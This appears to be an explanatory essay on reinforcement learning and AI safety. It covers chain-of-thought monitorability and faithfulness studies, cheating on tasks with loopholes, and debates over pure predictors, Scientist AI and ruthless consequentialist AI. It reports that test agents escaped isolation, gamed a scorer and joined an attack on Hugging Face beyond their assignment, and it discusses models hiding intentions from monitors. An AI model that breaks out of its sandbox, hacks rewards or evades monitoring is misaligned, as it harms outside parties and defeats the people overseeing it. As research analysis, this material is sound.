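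OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. More reinforcement learning is one possible reason, but Fortune (2026) reports that Astra also uses looped transformers. These pass information through the same layers several times, so a model can do more computation before it writes anything. The experts Fortune interviewed were less worried about the effect on Astra than about other companies taking the technique further.

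### Whether the reasoning reflects how the model decides

Readable reasoning can still misrepresent how a model reached its answer. Researchers often test for this by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the hint changes the model's answer, faithful reasoning should mention the hint.

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) concludes that they are. It suggests that a model rewarded only for correct answers benefits from openly weighing how much a professor's opinion is worth, while people rating ordinary models may prefer simpler explanations. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) measured how often the written steps were necessary for the answer. On mathematics, they were necessary 88% of the time for OpenAI's o4-mini and 9% of the time for GPT-5.4. Models from xAI and Google did not follow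 this pattern.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of reinforcement learning, because the models differ in other ways. The second also counts a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 as trained by reinforcement learning, but this is probably one of DeepSeek's distilled models, which were trained by imitation.

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, instead followed two small models through 800 steps of reinforcement learning. Another model read their reasoning and judged whether a hint had influenced the answer. The score multiplies the share of influenced answers that this monitor caught by the share of other answers that it correctly cleared, so 80% and 75% would give 0.60. These are the average changes on science, programming and general questions:

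| Training problems | Gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four subjects | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Programming | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early gains are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the best result from the first 300 steps, which is partly luck. Both models had learned to write long chains of thought before the experiment began, so it measures the effect of additional reinforcement learning. Even so, the results are evidence against the idea that outcome training steadily makes reasoning less faithful, though they give no reason to expect steady improvement either. Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to less varied responses and more attention to the question, and they found no sign that the answers depended more on the reasoning.

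Results with other measures are less favorable. *FaithRL* (2026) found no meaningful improvement in the faithfulness of individual steps during ordinary GRPO training. *RFEval* (2026), which inserts misleading arguments into a model's reasoning, reports that reinforcement learning can make the reasoning less faithful. A review, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), concludes that more reinforcement learning is not enough to make reasoning reliably faithful.

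Developers may be able to reverse some of the loss. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes further training that makes the chain of thought more informative about what the model will do. This training restored monitorability in models that had learned to compress their reasoning, and their task performance stayed stable. The paper does not establish whether the improvement would survive later training or pressure to evade a monitor.

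### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on cybersecurity tasks. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

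METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked rather than to steal the answers. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible and were looking for a way to pass anyway. They joined the attack even though they recognized it was outside their assignment.

In some ways the agents still resembled the people whose text they had learned from. They formed teams, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. One wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board" when it found the others. But very few people would break into an outside company to pass a test, so the fact that an agent writes like a person is weak evidence that it will show human restraint.

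The motive looks like reward hacking, so outcome training is an obvious possible cause. But the agents also had tools, a lot of time, impossible tasks and hundreds of collaborators, and OpenAI called one of the models, an internal one, highly persistent. Testing copies saved before and after particular training runs would be more informative than testing a base model, which probably couldn't work on such tasks for long enough. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to examine whether specific reinforcement learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour. METR's own investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training.

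The investigation also shows that reading a model's reasoning is still useful. METR worked out the agents' motives largely from about 1,300 transcripts that included their chains of thought. But it was unsure what some passages meant, and there was so much text that it relied heavily on other AI agents to analyze it, which it describes as often unreliable.

### Evidence that behavior can improve

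Newer models don't always behave worse. OpenAI says Astra is better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI credits changes ranging from the pretraining data to how it grades attempts during reinforcement learning. If that is right, a developer can continue with reinforcement learning and still improve behaviour by rewarding the right things.

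This is a company's assessment of its own product, and fewer flags could also mean that the monitors miss more. In June, METR found Sol's open cheating partly reassuring, because a developer that catches such behavior would probably also catch something worse. It credited OpenAI's extensive monitoring and its policy of not training against the chain of thought, since such training would give a model a reason to hide its intentions. But METR said it could become more worried if later models showed much less misbehavior, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Astra's lower number of flags probably reflects some real improvement, but it would be stronger evidence if Astra's reasoning had not also become harder to monitor.

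Closing loopholes is a simpler remedy. When Thaman restricted file access and made the checks stricter, the average cheating rate across models fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate hardly changed (83.2% before and 82.8% after). This made cheating harder without changing the models. Using the same measures during training would also leave less cheating to reward.

Thaman's results for Anthropic's models are the best evidence here that models trained with reinforcement learning can still behave well, although Thaman describes it as one part of their training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never cheated on the standard tasks. On harder versions with the same loopholes, they cheated 1.8% and 1.2% of the time, and every other model also cheated more often. The two Claude increases are small enough to be chance, but the rise across all the models fits the earlier calculation,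 in which cheating becomes more common as honest success becomes rarer.

We can't tell from these results where the good conduct came from. The models may have kept it from the human text they first learned to predict, or Anthropic may have trained it in later. To find out, researchers would have to run the same character tests on the base model and several versions saved later in training, and only Anthropic has all of them.

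## Is the dispute over pure predictors now moot?

The dispute is only partly moot. We no longer need to know how clever a pure predictor must be to forecast whether AI systems will stay at human level, because developers no longer rely on prediction alone. But how clever it must be still affects what abilities reinforcement learning can build on, how dangerous a base model could be, and whether proposals to build advanced AI that only predicts make sense. Imitation may also still determine how well systems perform on tasks where the result can't be checked to assign a reward.

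### The case that it is moot

The reviewer who objected to the title of Yudkowsky's post also called the underlying question "academic in 2024". The question was what a future GPT could do if it had only learned to predict human text. By then developers were also using synthetic data, human ratings and other training methods, so nobody was likely to build such a GPT.

The argument that the dispute is moot seems to be that it mattered because people wanted to know whether systems like GPT would stop at human level. The systems companies release are no longer pure predictors, so people couldn't use a limit on pure predictors to judge what to expect from these systems.

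The dispute is moot for forecasting. In 2023, the only answer to someone who expected language models to stay below the best programmers was thought experiments about hashes and prime numbers. Now the contest results are enough. Whether predicting text is harder than being human matters even less, since no decision about AI seems to depend on it. But people still make the mistake of thinking that the smartest writer sets the ceiling. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* describes this as a common argument, and its author admits to having been confused about it for a long time.

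But the dispute is moot only if it had no use besides forecasting. The reviewer named one other use, practice on a simple question before harder ones, but the dispute has more important uses too.

### What reinforcement learning has to work with

Reinforcement learning starts from the abilities a model gained in pretraining, including any that imitation hides. Imitation hid abilities in this way in the chess network that Jiao and colleagues studied. If predicting text builds abilities far beyond the human level that never show in the model's writing, a short run of reinforcement learning could produce a sudden jump in performance. If prediction builds roughly human abilities, progress should depend more on the rewards and take longer. Which of these is true therefore affects how much warning developers would get.

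Pretraining may also influence a model's motives. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* compares it to a market in which traders bet on the next token, and those who predict human text badly lose their money. Reinforcement learning then moves money from the traders behind failed attempts to those behind successful ones, but only traders who still have money after pretraining have much influence. This would explain why a few examples of helpfulness can make a model helpful in many situations, since human text already contains many helpful people.

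The post argues that this fails above human level because the training text contains no real superintelligence. A model that becomes one has to extrapolate, and it may not end up with the values that people would reach if they grew wiser. A commenter expects the model's motives to persist, because it wouldn't suddenly decide to predict what a superintelligence would do. The danger the commenter sees is a character that resented people all along and shows it only once it has power. On both views, what the model learned from human text still matters after reinforcement learning.

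### Whether a base model could be dangerous before any reward

Developers make a base model before they train it on rewards, so any danger from the base model would arise before that training. Under Yudkowsky's post, one commenter argued, much as Cohen and Hutter do about imitators, that even an implausibly good predictor might be safe, because producing text that led to a world takeover would be a prediction error. Another commenter replied that this depends on training giving the system the aim its developers intended. The first agreed that this isn't guaranteed, but said the worry also depends on training working, since it starts from an extraordinarily good predictor.

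The first commenter allowed one exception, for a model that expects the text it is predicting to include its own output. That is less far-fetched now that language models write so much of the text on the web. Such a model could make a prediction come true by publishing it.

Whether or not either ceiling holds, a base model might also be dangerous without being cleverer than people, since many copies working together could do more than any one person. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that even an ordinary human instinct for self-preservation could then be a serious danger.

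Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post thought base models were safe for a different reason. The commenter drew on the AI researcher Yann LeCun's argument that an imitator's errors accumulate. In a chess commentary, for example, a model may write that the queen was captured when it wasn't, then continue as if it had been. If people have to keep correcting the model, it can't do a thousand years of science unsupervised. Someone replied that contact with the outside world might correct it just as well.

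A superhuman predictor could have been fairly harmless because it couldn't keep a long project on track. If that was a real safeguard, reinforcement learning weakens it by training models on their own long attempts, including their mistakes.

### A return to pure prediction

Some researchers want to build advanced AI around a predictor. Bengio and colleagues call their proposal Scientist AI. One part generates theories that could explain the available data, and another uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The researchers want it to help human scientists, check the actions of other AI systems, and assist research on building smarter AI safely.

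Scientist AI is supposed to explain people instead of imitating them. In the multiplication example, an imitator should write 398 one time in five. Scientist AI should be nearly certain that the product is 408, and separately predict that a person will write 398 one time in five. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio describes this as asking what the AI believes rather than what a human would say. He accepts that the system might withhold knowledge but argues that it wouldn't lie.

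The plan works only if prediction is not limited to human level. The system checks another AI by estimating the probability that a proposed action will cause harm, and it blocks the action if the risk is too high. If the system understood no more than people do, a superhuman AI could probably get a harmful action past it.

The plan also needs a very clever predictor to have no goals of its own. Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, takes it as a design principle that a system can understand the world to any depth without having preferences about what happens. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that training an assistant to please people teaches it to care about the consequences of what it writes, whereas the predictor is never trained to act or hold a conversation. Predictions can also make themselves true, as when an election forecast changes the result. To avoid this, Bengio and colleagues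 suggest having the system answer as if it didn't exist or couldn't affect the world.

Bengio also argues that predictors with goals make up an exponentially small part of all possible predictors, so one is unlikely to arise by accident. This isn't enough by itself, because networks that predict text well are also a tiny fraction of all possible networks, yet training finds them reliably. He also needs to show that training doesn't favor predictors with goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a mathematical framework that LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents as a formal safety case. The framework's value will depend on how closely real networks match its assumptions.

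*Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* argues that Scientist AI would have the same alignment failures as an agent. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the 80,000 Hours podcast, says the biggest practical objection until recently was that people want agents. Bengio now believes the honest predictor can be turned into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics doubt that the approach is technically solid and worry that it will arrive too late to matter.

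### Tasks without a checkable answer

Reinforcement learning has made the most progress in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. If the gains don't spread to tasks such as writing or giving advice, how well models do those tasks will still depend largely on imitation and human ratings.

Some evidence suggests that gains in one checkable subject spread to others. In Karan and Du's experiment, a model trained by reinforcement learning only on mathematics also improved at programming and science questions. But it beat the untrained model, sampled at a low temperature, by only 2.5 and 4.6 percentage points, so most of the apparent transfer may come from choosing likely answers more consistently.

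The gold medals at the 2025 mathematics olympiad are more encouraging, because people had to mark the proofs. But they aren't clear evidence of transfer, since the companies may have rewarded proofs directly during training. Byrnes is less positive about language models in the comments on his post *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. He thinks it is widely agreed that they do best on self-contained tasks and tend to fail in unusual private codebases, and that mathematicians haven't seen them invent useful new concepts.

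None of this measures transfer to work that has no right answer. A better test would train one copy of a model on mathematics alone, then have people compare its essays or advice with those of a copy without that training, without knowing which was which.

### Byrnes's two possibilities

Byrnes argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* that imitation has an important limit. An AI that founds companies or invents new sciences must have a way to find actions that work, because random actions almost never would. He knows of only two ways that could take an AI that far. It can imitate skilled people, or it can search for actions that achieve its goals, which he calls consequentialism. He expects a consequentialist AI to be ruthless unless someone works out how to prevent it, because such a search uses any means available.

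This leaves two possibilities. If language models keep getting their abilities mainly from imitation, they will never get far beyond human knowledge, and superintelligence will come from some other kind of AI that relies on consequentialism. If someone does get language models far beyond human knowledge, they will do it by adding consequentialism, which will remove the safety that came from imitation. Byrnes expects the first, but he thinks the danger is much the same either way.

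Several commenters doubted that imitation and searching for ways to reach a goal are the only options. One pointed out that people also learn a lot from observations that surprise them. Scientist AI is supposed to learn in roughly this way. It would still need some way to choose experiments, and Bengio and colleagues say that its probabilities are enough for that. If two theories are equally likely, the system should suggest an experiment for which they predict opposite results, because an experiment for which they predict the same result wouldn't help decide between them. Choosing experiments this way is a search for a useful result, but a very narrow one. Byrnes is happy for ruthless AI to play chess or design chips, so the danger he describes depends on how much of the world the goal covers.

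### The sealed box

Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world and opening it after the equivalent of thousands of years. People went from the Stone Age to modern science without anyone giving them new training data. Byrnes thinks today's language models couldn't do anything comparable.

The models could try to keep their discoveries as text in their context window (the text a model can read at one time), but Byrnes thinks they handle large amounts of unfamiliar, interconnected material badly. Otherwise, their weights have to be updated, which requires a way to choose which new ideas to keep. If the models keep whatever seems right, errors build up. Suppose one accepted idea in 20 is wrong and each new idea relies on 20 earlier ones. Then only 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of new ideas rely entirely on correct ones, even without any new mistakes. Byrnes concludes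 that the choice has to depend on what works. Over the centuries, updating the weights this way would replace nearly everything the models had learned from people, including their decency.

A commenter replied that a perfect imitator of people would also invent writing and everything that followed, since people did. If the models in the box fail to do this, the commenter argued, they are imitating people badly, and their failure doesn't show that imitation has a limit. The commenter added that human inventors pursue goals without being ruthless because they have social instincts, and asked why a model couldn't learn to do the same by imitation. Another commenter thought continued training in good character would more likely than not keep such models nice.

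Byrnes answered that language models can imitate Joe today, or Joe after a month of studying category theory, but not the process that takes him from one to the other, at least not for a subject missing from the training data. If he is right, imitation does put a ceiling on how far a model can build on its own discoveries. The model could still be better than any living person at using what people already know.

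Byrnes proposes an experiment that could test part of this. Researchers would train a model on text with all traces of linear algebra removed, then give it linear algebra textbooks and ask it questions that go beyond them. He predicts that the model will fail, because understanding eigenvectors requires first understanding matrices, and the model has only a fixed number of layers per token to work out the whole subject. A person would study for weeks, and her brain would change as she learned.

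One commenter objected that the model can write explanations for itself and read them back, and that reinforcement learning could teach it which explanations help. The theorems about chains of thought support this in principle, since a transformer that writes enough intermediate steps can carry out very long calculations. Byrnes accepts that it could follow such steps mechanically but doesn't think this would amount to understanding. He says nobody has run the experiment. A small model might fail just because it is small, so a convincing test would probably require pretraining a large one from scratch.
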